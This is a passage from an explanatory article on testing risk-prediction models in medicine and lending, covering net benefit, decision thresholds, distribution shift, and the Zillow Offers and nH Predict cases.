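Developers can reduce these problems by repeating the procedure separately for routine and complicated cases, or for people who did and did not default. Each group then has its own guarantee, but needs its own set-aside records. A 90% interval requires at least nine people per group, and far more to be dependable. Developers can also use wider intervals for patients whose stays are harder to forecast. But they cannot give each person a separate guarantee by dividing the groups further. Few patients share exactly the same age, test results and history, so there are too few matching cases to measure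 an error rate. Statisticians have proved that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every combination of inputs without further assumptions or intervals too wide to use.

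## Decision thresholds and the cost of errors

A forecast error causes harm when it leads someone to make a worse decision. If doctors treat everyone whose forecast risk is above 10%, a patient with a true risk of 12% and a forecast of 8% goes without treatment. The harm a model does therefore depends on how many people it puts on the wrong side of the threshold and how serious each mistake is.

### Missed patients and false alarms

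Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, 5% of whom deteriorate, and the model flags everyone whose forecast risk is 10% or more. Testers set out the results in a confusion table.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Three measures come from this table. In this example, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (also called precision) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate.

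Sensitivity = 400 / 500 = 80%

Specificity = 8,075 / 9,500 = 85%

Positive predictive value = 400 / 1,825 = 22%

The predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 1% of 10,000 ward patients deteriorate, a model with the same 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity would catch 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients and raise 1,485 false alarms. Its predictive value would be 5%, meaning that about 19 in 20 alerts would be false. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the model's sensitivity and specificity to a hospital with such wards.

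False alarms take up staff time. In the example, nurses check four to five patients for each one who deteriorates. If a check takes 15 minutes, the 1,825 checks take about 456 hours, or a little over an hour for each patient caught. This assumes one alert per patient, but a model that rescores patients several times an hour, as Epic's sepsis model does, can flag the same person repeatedly. At four alerts per flagged patient, staff would receive 7,300 alerts. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, but it may then miss a patient who gets worse in that time.

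Too many alerts can also reduce the number of patients whom staff help. On the ward that displayed Epic's deterioration score as colored icons, charge nurses acknowledged only 18.6% of alerts. If nurses in the example responded to the same share, and were no better than chance at picking out the real cases, they would reach about 74 of the 500 deteriorating patients, or 15%, even though the model's sensitivity would still be 80%. If a higher threshold cut the number of deteriorating patients flagged from 400 to 280, but nurses trusted the alerts more and answered half of them, they would reach 140.

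### Net benefit

To choose between two models, or between a model and no model, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more patient. Vickers and Elkin (2006) showed in *Decision curve analysis* that the decision threshold determines this number.

Let B be the benefit of checking a patient who is about to deteriorate, and H the harm of checking one who is not. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit of a check is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. At the threshold, t, the two are equal, because that is the risk at which a doctor would be equally willing to check or not:

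t × B = (1 − t) × H

H / B = t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 10%, H / B is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. A doctor who acts at 10% therefore considers a missed patient nine times as harmful as an unnecessary check, which is how the surgeons' 10% threshold for ovarian tumors implied the same ratio. Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

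Here n is the number of people assessed. For the example:

Net benefit = 400 / 10,000 − (1,425 / 10,000) × 1/9 = 0.040 − 0.016 = 0.024

If the hospital instead checked everyone, it would catch all 500 deteriorating patients but make 9,500 unnecessary checks, for a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.106 = −0.056. Checking no one has a net benefit of 0. The model has the highest net benefit of the three options, equal to catching 242 deteriorating patients among the 10,000 with no false alarms.

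Using a model is better than doing nothing, meaning its net benefit is positive, whenever its predictive value is higher than the threshold. Here the predictive value is 22% and the threshold is 10%. But if the hospital would accept only three false alarms to catch one patient, its threshold is 25%, and the same 1,825 alerts would do more harm than good.

In a test of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit is about 0.020 to 0.028. When two options have overlapping intervals, the hospital should still choose the one with the higher estimate under standard decision theory, since it has to use one of them in the meantime. The uncertainty matters mainly for deciding whether to collect more data first.

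### Decision curves

Doctors and patients may reasonably disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) treats this exchange rate as subjective and recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values, as a decision curve. The table gives four points on the example's curve, with invented counts for the other thresholds.

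| Threshold | False alarms accepted per patient caught | Patients caught | False alarms | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 481 | 2,944 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 19 | 460 | 2,265 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 9 | 400 | 1,425 | 0.024 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 4 | 280 | 720 | 0.010 | −0.188 |

The useful comparison is within each row. The model has a higher net benefit than both alternatives at all four thresholds, so people can agree to use it even if they prefer different thresholds among the four. Its advantage over checking everyone is smallest at 2%, where unnecessary checks are given very little weight. A hospital has to base its threshold on a judgment about harm rather than on the highest net benefit in the table, because net benefit is generally highest at the lowest thresholds.

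Riley and colleagues plotted a decision curve for their model of death after a heart attack. The model had a positive net benefit at every threshold below 44%, and at all thresholds it did better than treating everyone, even though its high forecasts overestimated the risk. They recommend choosing the range of thresholds before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient groups. A developer who chooses the range afterwards can pick the part of the curve where the model looks best.

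The same table shows how poor calibration reduces net benefit. Suppose a programming error halves every forecast while the hospital keeps its threshold at 10%. The model then flags only patients whose original forecast was at least 20%, so it catches 280 patients and raises 720 false alarms. With false alarms weighted at one ninth, the net benefit falls from 0.024 to 0.020. If the error instead doubled every forecast, the model would flag everyone whose original forecast was at least 5%, and the net benefit would be 0.021.

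Net benefit counts a flagged patient who deteriorates as a success even if nobody reaches the bedside in time, so it can't replace a trial of the alerts. It also gives every false alarm the same weight, although one patient may lose five minutes' sleep and another may go to intensive care unnecessarily. The formula leaves out the burden of obtaining the forecast too. If the model needed an extra blood test, and the hospital would test at most 100 patients to catch one more deteriorating patient, the tester should subtract 1/100 from the model's net benefit, which would reduce it from 0.024 to 0.014.

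### The break-even risk on a loan

A lender can often put both errors in money. Suppose a loan earns 100 if the borrower repays and loses 900 if the borrower defaults. For a borrower whose risk of default is p:

Expected profit = (1 − p) × 100 − p × 900 = 100 − 1,000p

The expected profit is zero when p is 10%, so a lender interested only in profit approves applicants below 10% and refuses those above. In general:

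Break-even risk = gain from a repaid loan / (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

Now suppose the lender approves 10,000 borrowers with a forecast default risk of 8%. It expects to earn 100 − 80 = 20 per loan, or 200,000 in all. If 12% default instead, it earns 100 − 120 = −20 per loan and loses 200,000. The lender would have been better off refusing them all, however well the model ranked them.

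An equally large error farther from the break-even risk would have done less damage. Borrowers with a forecast of 2% who default at 6% earn the lender 40 each instead of 80, but approving them was still right. Lenders should therefore check calibration most carefully near the break-even risk, where an average over all borrowers can hide a costly error. Overestimated risk is harder to notice. If the model forecasts 12% for applicants whose true risk is 8%, the lender refuses them and gives up 20 each, but no loss appears in its accounts.

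The break-even risk also changes with the terms of the loan. If the lender can seize a car and so loses only 400 on a default, it can accept risks of up to 20%. If it charges more interest and earns 125 on each repaid loan, the break-even rises to 12.2%. But higher payments are harder to keep up with, and safer borrowers may go elsewhere, so the default rate may rise too. A lender that changes its prices has to test its forecasts again under the new prices.

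### Who sets the weights

In a hospital, false alarms and missed cases often harm different people. A nurse loses time to an unnecessary check, while a missed patient may die. A threshold chosen only by the ward staff might be too high, and one chosen only by patients' families might produce more alerts than the staff can answer. This is a good reason to consult both groups, as Riley and colleagues suggest. The threshold should also depend on the action. An extra set of vital signs might be reasonable at a 5% risk, but calling the rapid response team only at 20%.

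The usual objection to a profit threshold in lending is that it ignores the refused applicant. Among applicants with a 12% risk of default, 88 in 100 would have repaid, and they lose the benefit of the loan. Suppose a borrower gains 150 from a loan they repay, perhaps because it buys a car they need for work, and loses 600 if they default. The average applicant at 12% would then gain 0.88 × 150 − 0.12 × 600 = 60 from an approval. The lender would lose 20, leaving a combined gain of 40. Counting both parties, the break-even risk is 250 / (250 + 1,500) = 14.3%, above the lender's 10%.

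One reply is that default harms borrowers too, sometimes severely. If it cost the borrower 2,100 instead of 600, the joint break-even would fall to 250 / (250 + 3,000) = 7.7%. A lender that counted applicants' gains and losses as well as its own would then refuse more of them. The objection is right that the profit threshold leaves out the effects on borrowers, but this doesn't show that the threshold is too strict.

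Lenders can also reply that they can't stay in business by making loans that lose 20 each. This is a fair point about who should pay, but it doesn't reduce the applicant's loss. If the first set of figures is right, a government could cover the lender's 20 with a loan guarantee, and the average applicant would gain 60. A third reply is that refused applicants can go to another lender. That reduces their loss if lenders use different models, but helps little if they all use the same score.

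Net benefit can be calculated at any threshold, so it works with either view. A tester could report it at both 10% and 14.3% to show whether a new model helps only the lender or is still useful when applicants' interests are also counted. Finding out what a loan is worth to borrowers is harder, because a lender records its own gains and losses but not theirs.

### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow bore the cost of its own forecast errors. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. Its profit on each home depended on forecasting the resale price three to six months ahead.

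On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced in its quarterly shareholder letter that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. That was about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it was about to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. The part of the company that contained Zillow Offers lost about $881 million before tax in 2021, including running costs as well as overpayment.

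Zillow blamed its loss on the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but some of it may have come from how managers used the forecasts. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had tried to buy more homes by offering well above what its algorithms and analysts estimated they were worth.

A company that buys homes based on price forecasts can lose money even if the forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of the company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, then out of 100 offers the company buys 40 homes for too much and 10 for too little. It overpays by an average of $12,000 per home bought, although the average error over all 100 offers is zero. A tester who scored the forecasts on every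 home in a city would miss this, so the test has to cover the homes the company would end up buying.

### nH Predict

With nH Predict, the alleged harm fell on patients. The software forecasts, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, reviews such stays for insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. naviHealth began reviewing stays for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020.

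The harm from an error in such a forecast depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose that half of patients like a new arrival need 17 days of care or fewer, and 90% need 30 days or fewer. A forecast of 17 days is useful for planning, because staff can arrange home care and adjust the date if recovery is slow. If an insurer stopped paying on day 17, half of these patients would lose cover too soon, even though the forecast was the correct median. If a day too few were nine times as harmful as a day too many, a limit of 30 days would minimize the expected quantile loss described earlier.

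Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals, overriding the judgment of patients' own doctors, and that staff had to follow its output or risk losing their jobs. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast number of days.

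UnitedHealth gives a very different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve cover but can't deny it. By its account, they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. But UnitedHealth also says coordinators use the forecast to help schedule reviews of a patient's need for care, so the forecast can still affect when a physician first considers ending someone's cover.

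The most widely repeated figure in the case is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on their allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which UnitedHealth denies. Even if the allegation is true, it covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't give the model's error rate. The plaintiffs' original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. To measure the model's error, a tester would have to compare its forecasts with how many days of skilled care patients turned out to need.

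No court has decided whether the central allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case, which required him to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let two contract claims continue. Those two claims rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. The plaintiffs had not completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit, but Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that the company answered successful appeals with new denials.

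In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company used it, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The District Court's *Order* (2026) does not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage, leaving that for later in the case. It also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is relevant evidence, but it may also reflect naviHealth's reviewers and procedures, and it doesn't show which denials were wrong.

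Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's data, rules or source code, because they were not relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about how staff used the forecasts without being able to test the forecasts themselves. The case could end with a ruling on whether physicians made the decisions, as the insurance documents promised, but no finding on how accurate the model was.

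The plaintiffs now argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance. On September 1, 2026, the District Court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied all liability but admitted that it had not covered the care Lokken received after the denial.

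As of October 12, 2026, Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed no ruling on the merits and no decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent other members as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class status and called for the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, since the court issued another scheduling order on September 18. Humana, another large insurer, faces similar allegations about the same software in a separate *Class Action Complaint* (2024) in Kentucky.

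## When the population or the environment changes

A model can pass every test on past records and then fail in use because the people it assesses, or the conditions they live in, have changed. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, because the data the model receives in use differ from the data its developers and validators worked with. Nobody can test for every future change, but validators can find out in advance which changes would do the most harm, and hospitals and lenders can decide when the model should give no forecast.

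### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for a person's inputs and y for the outcome. The share of people with a particular combination of the two is:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how common those inputs are, and p(y | x) is how often people with those inputs have the outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. For example, a lender that used to serve mostly salaried employees might start to attract self-employed people. If both groups default as often as before, a model that includes employment type can stay well calibrated, although it may be less accurate for people unlike those in its development data.

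Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs. If a large local employer closes, borrowers with the same recorded characteristics as last year's will default more often, and the model's forecasts of default will be too low. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, attribute concept shift between hospitals to different standards of care and to factors missing from the data, such as genetic changes in a tumor.

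Prevalence shift is a change in how common an outcome is, without a change in the characteristics of people who have it or of people who don't. This can happen when a hospital moves a model from a specialist clinic to general wards. Sick patients have similar test results in both places, but they make up a smaller share of patients on the wards. A given abnormal result is then less likely to come from a sick patient, so the same forecast corresponds to a lower actual risk.

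Real changes often combine all three. Bertsimas and colleagues built models to forecast whether cancer would return after liver surgery, using patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more the test patients differed from the development patients, the worse the calibration tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Six hospitals provide few independent comparisons. The measure of difference also included outcomes as well as inputs, so the result doesn't show which kind of shift worsened calibration. It does suggest that a hospital choosing among published models should start with one whose development patients had an outcome rate close to its own.

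### When the outcome becomes rarer

A shift in prevalence can make a useful model harmful without changing its AUC. The table repeats the earlier example of 10,000 hospital patients with deterioration becoming rarer, while the model's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 85%.

| Patients who deteriorate | Caught | False alarms | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Net benefit at the 10% threshold |
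|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 1,425 | 22% | 0.024 |
| 2% | 160 | 1,470 | 10% | 0.000 |
| 1% | 80 | 1,485 | 5% | −0.009 |

At a deterioration rate of 1%, the net benefit is 80 / 10,000 − (1,485 / 10,000) × 1/9 = −0.0085. This is worse than checking nobody and equivalent to making 765 unnecessary checks per 10,000 patients without identifying any patient who deteriorates. The break-even deterioration rate is about 2%, so a hospital could decide in advance not to use these alerts on wards below that rate.

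If the hospital knows the new rate, it can correct the forecasts. The calculation uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

Corrected odds = forecast odds × (new outcome odds / old outcome odds)

When the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the last term is 0.0101 / 0.0526 = 0.19. A forecast of 10% has odds of 0.111, and multiplying these by 0.19 gives odds of 0.021, or a risk of about 2%. A true risk of 10% now corresponds to an original forecast of about 37%.

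Suppose 60 of the 500 deteriorating patients and 60 of the 9,500 others in the original test had forecasts above 37%. On the new wards, the corrected model would catch 12 deteriorating patients and raise about 63 false alarms. Its net benefit would be 0.0005, so the correction prevents the harm but leaves a model that is hardly worth running.

The correction can also be wrong. If patients on the new wards deteriorate less often because they are younger and have better vital signs, the change is a covariate shift. The model already gives these patients lower forecasts, and the formula would lower them again. A hospital therefore needs to know why the rate fell, as well as by how much.

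*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, although it involves detecting disease in images rather than forecasting it. Eleven teams built systems to find early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. About 12% of the images in the full test set showed such changes. The best system had an AUC of 0.920, and when it was set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, 32% of its flags were correct. The organizers then resampled the images to have one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones, which they considered realistic for routine check-ups. Only 3.5% of the flags were then correct. The lower share of abnormal images explains nearly all of this fall. The first result implies false alarms on about 27% of normal images, and at that same rate only about 3% of flags would be correct in the resampled set.

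### Importance weighting

A lender that expects different customers next year would like to know how well its model will do on them, without waiting 12 months for defaults. Importance weighting estimates this from an old test by giving more weight to people who will become more common. The weight for someone with inputs x is:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

The source is the population in the old test. Multiplying p_source(x) by the weight p_target(x)/p_source(x) gives p_target(x), so the weighted average of the old errors equals the average error expected in the target population, provided that p(y | x) has not changed.

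Suppose half of the borrowers in the old test were employees and half were self-employed, and the model's Brier score was 0.08 for employees and 0.16 for self-employed people, or 0.12 overall. If the lender now expects 30% employees and 70% self-employed people, the weights are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for employees and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for self-employed people. The weighted score is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.16 = 0.136, so the lender should expect somewhat larger errors than in the old test.

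With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count how common each one is, so testers usually train a second model to tell source records from target records and convert its probabilities into weights. If the two sets are the same size and a source record has an 80% probability of belonging to the target, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An AUC near 0.5 means the second model separates the two populations no better than chance.

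Weighting the old test records fails if the target population includes a group that was absent from the test, because no weight can make up for missing records. It is also unreliable if the group had only a few records. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test records have a weight of 50.5 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 39. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted records, and just over half of the total weight falls on 10 records.

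A more serious problem is that the recorded inputs may have changed when the people they describe have not. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested importance weighting on a model that forecasts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They first simulated a real change by adding customers who listened less. Importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an estimate that was off by 0.12. They then simulated a software fault that set the listening figures of half the customers to zero. Importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because the fault made active customers look as if they had stopped listening, although their chance of canceling was the same as before.

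A hospital could make the same mistake if a laboratory connection failed and its software filled the gaps with normal values. Patients would appear healthier than they are, and importance weighting would estimate the model's performance on healthy people.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in old data with known outcomes, then applying weights based only on inputs that the fault did not affect. They tested this on loan records with simulated missing values. Their estimates of the default model's accuracy were off by an average of 6.7 percentage points when they assumed no change, 1.8 with importance weighting alone, and 1.5 with the combined method. For the F1 score, however, assuming no change did slightly better than the combined method. The experiments also assumed that somebody had already identified the fault, which is often the hardest part.

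### The population stability index

Many lenders monitor their applicants with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each category or score band with the share expected from the development data. If e is the expected share and a is the actual share, then:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

For a mix that moves from 50/50 to 30/70:

PSI = (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.102 + 0.067 = 0.17

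An unchanged mix has a PSI of 0. By convention, a value above 0.1 counts as a significant shift, so this change would prompt a review. Yet in the example above, it raised the Brier score only from 0.12 to 0.136.

The population stability index (PSI) can miss a large rise in defaults because it doesn't use outcomes. Suppose a lender's borrowers are still half employees and half self-employed, but default rates double, from 4% to 8% among employees and from 8% to 16% among the self-employed. The PSI for employment type is 0, but the lender has twice as many defaults as it forecast. Calculating the index separately for each input can also hide a covariate shift. If half of all borrowers still have low incomes and half still have large debts, both indexes stay at 0 even if the share with both problems rises from 10% to 40%.

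*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared such warnings with actual failures during the covid-19 pandemic on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of a sale. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020 and used data from the following months to calibrate prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After July 2020, coverage, the share of sets that contained the right answer, fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77 points on another. The PSI and two other shift detectors raised a warning on all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the fall in coverage.

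Each model's reliance on a single input was a better guide. The top input's share of importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the fall in coverage, though one model with a 43% share lost almost no coverage. There were only eight tasks, and the relationship was weak for random forests and neural networks. Still, a validator can check this reliance before a model goes into use, and if it is heavy, it is worth testing what happens when that input changes.

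### When lenders change their behavior

The best-known concept shift in lending came from a change in how lenders chose borrowers. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitization.

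A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure. Investors can't verify that sort of judgment, so they price the loan using recorded facts such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore gains little from asking. Rajan and colleagues found signs of this in interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

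Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same credit score. Of these, 80 have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, and 20 have insecure jobs and a 30% risk. A careful lender rejects the 20, so 5% of its borrowers default, and a model fitted to its records will forecast 5% for anyone with that score. If the lender stops asking about jobs and approves all 100, then 4 + 6 = 10 will default. The recorded inputs have not changed, so the model will still forecast 5% when the risk is 10%.

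Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common. The model predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onward, and its error grew as securitization increased. The shortfall was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the home's value. These were the borrowers for whom a lender's own inquiries had mattered most. The researchers also fitted a model to some of the earlier loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was about zero, so testing on newer loans did not alone explain the later failure.

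There is good evidence that falling house prices caused only part of the model's error. The model also forecast too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, and refitted the model on more recent loans, about half of the error remained. These results don't prove that securitization explains the rest.

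Later evidence suggests the problem is broader. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both logistic regression and machine-learning models were often very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were fitted to, including loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. They argue that the relationship between the inputs known when a loan is made and the later events that trigger default changes over time. A small deposit, for example, is much riskier just before house prices fall than just before they rise. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests.

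These mortgage models are old, and lenders can refit their models more easily today. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared ways of updating a model that predicts loan default, using 1.35 million consumer loans. A model fitted to loans made before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.608 on loans made from 2010 to 2018, while one refitted every year averaged 0.661. Recalibrating the old model each year cut its average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points but left the AUC at 0.608. The gain from refitting is probably overstated, because each year's model was fitted to the previous year's loans, including outcomes that a real lender would not yet have known.

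### Explaining a fall in performance

When a model's performance score falls, a lender has to decide whether to replace the model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) offers a four-step procedure for diagnosing a fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers.

1. Check for chance. The validator resamples the old and new data many times to get a confidence interval for the fall. If the lender's limit is a 20% fall, the validator investigates further only when the whole interval is beyond that limit.
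2. Adjust for the mix of products. The validator sets aside products that exist in only one period and reweights the rest of the old data to match the new mix.
3. Adjust for covariate shift. The validator reweights the old data again so that borrowers' inputs match those of the new borrowers, using the importance weights described earlier.
4. Attribute whatever remains to the model. The lender then considers recalibrating, redesigning or replacing it.

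Wang tested the procedure on simulated data with known causes. In one case, the share of borrowers from a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained practically the whole fall. In another case, the inputs stayed the same but became less informative, and the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting the old data gave 75.4%, so the procedure correctly attributed the fall to the model.

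Real cases will be harder to interpret than these simulations. Even in the second simulation, the model used to detect differences between old and new borrowers had an AUC of 0.644, although there were no differences to find. It had probably overfitted, so a validator should score it on records it wasn't trained on. In the third step, a validator could also mistake a broken data feed for new borrowers, as in the music subscription example.

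Correctly explaining why a model's performance fell doesn't make the model fit for use. If a model's KS statistic has dropped to 21.5% because the lender's borrowers changed, the model still can't separate good risks from bad ones very well. Knowing the cause does help the lender choose a remedy, such as collecting new inputs that distinguish among high-risk borrowers.

### Two medical tests on different patients

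In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to identify chronic kidney disease in a public data set of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The models performed well in internal tests but very poorly when applied to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
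| Patients tested | 61 | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | about 62% | 24% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Average calibration error | 0.00–0.02 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage of 90% conformal sets | 0.80–0.98 | 0.21–0.25 |

Eniolade calls this a stress test and warns against reading it as a formal external validation. The Boston records are a small sample released for developing software, and only 23 of the patients had kidney disease. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so the study filled them with typical values from Vellore. The perfect AUC also suggests that the Vellore patients were unusually easy to classify.

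Prevalence differed by 39 percentage points, so a model that gave every Boston patient the Vellore average would have had a calibration error of about 0.39. The actual errors were close to 0.76, which is what a model would get by giving every patient a probability of nearly 100%. Logistic regression also gave every Boston patient a set containing a single answer, and that answer was correct for 23 of the 97 patients, the same as the number who had the disease, so it most likely classified everyone as ill.

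Differences between the patients probably don't fully explain this. The study defined kidney disease in Boston by a formula based mainly on creatinine, a substance measured in the blood, and creatinine was also one of the models' inputs. A model that gave creatinine suitable weight should have ranked these patients well. The filled-in values may have distorted the predictions, or an input may have meant something different at the two hospitals. The test therefore illustrates how badly a model can fail when it is moved between data systems, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy a carefully transferred model would lose.

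Eniolade suggests that falling conformal coverage could alert staff to a shift, but nobody can calculate coverage until the outcomes are known. Empty conformal sets, which occur when no outcome is plausible enough under the model, are a related sign that is available sooner. The gradient-boosted model gave empty sets to 53% of Boston patients, compared with about 3% in Vellore. Logistic regression gave none to the Boston patients, so the absence of empty sets doesn't rule out a shift.

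In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) separated patients by how closely they resembled the development data, instead of relying on one overall score. They used data from 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals, and held out each hospital in turn for testing. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days.

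The researchers measured how closely patients resembled the development patients by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. It reconstructs familiar kinds of patient well and unusual ones badly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. The researchers called a patient dissimilar if the error was larger than for 90% of the development patients. A hospital can share the trained autoencoder without sharing patient records, which makes the method practical for outside validators.

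At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse when that hospital was the test site than it did on held-out patients from the hospitals where it was developed. For three of the four, the gap shrank or disappeared once the researchers weighted the test patients to resemble the development patients. In those three cases, the model was still reliable for patients like those it was developed on, although a standard external validation would have counted against it.

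At the remaining site, Hospital 5, weighting barely narrowed the gap. It raised the death rate from 2.7% to only 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded inputs had different risks there than at the other hospitals, which would be a concept shift that weighting the inputs cannot correct. However, Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, compared with the 57 expected at the other hospitals' rate, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

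At all five hospitals, the Brier score was worse for dissimilar patients. But these patients may well be sicker, and the Brier score tends to be worse where deaths are more common. The AUC, which doesn't have this problem, also differed between the groups, but each group had too few deaths to determine how large those differences are.

### What can be tested before use

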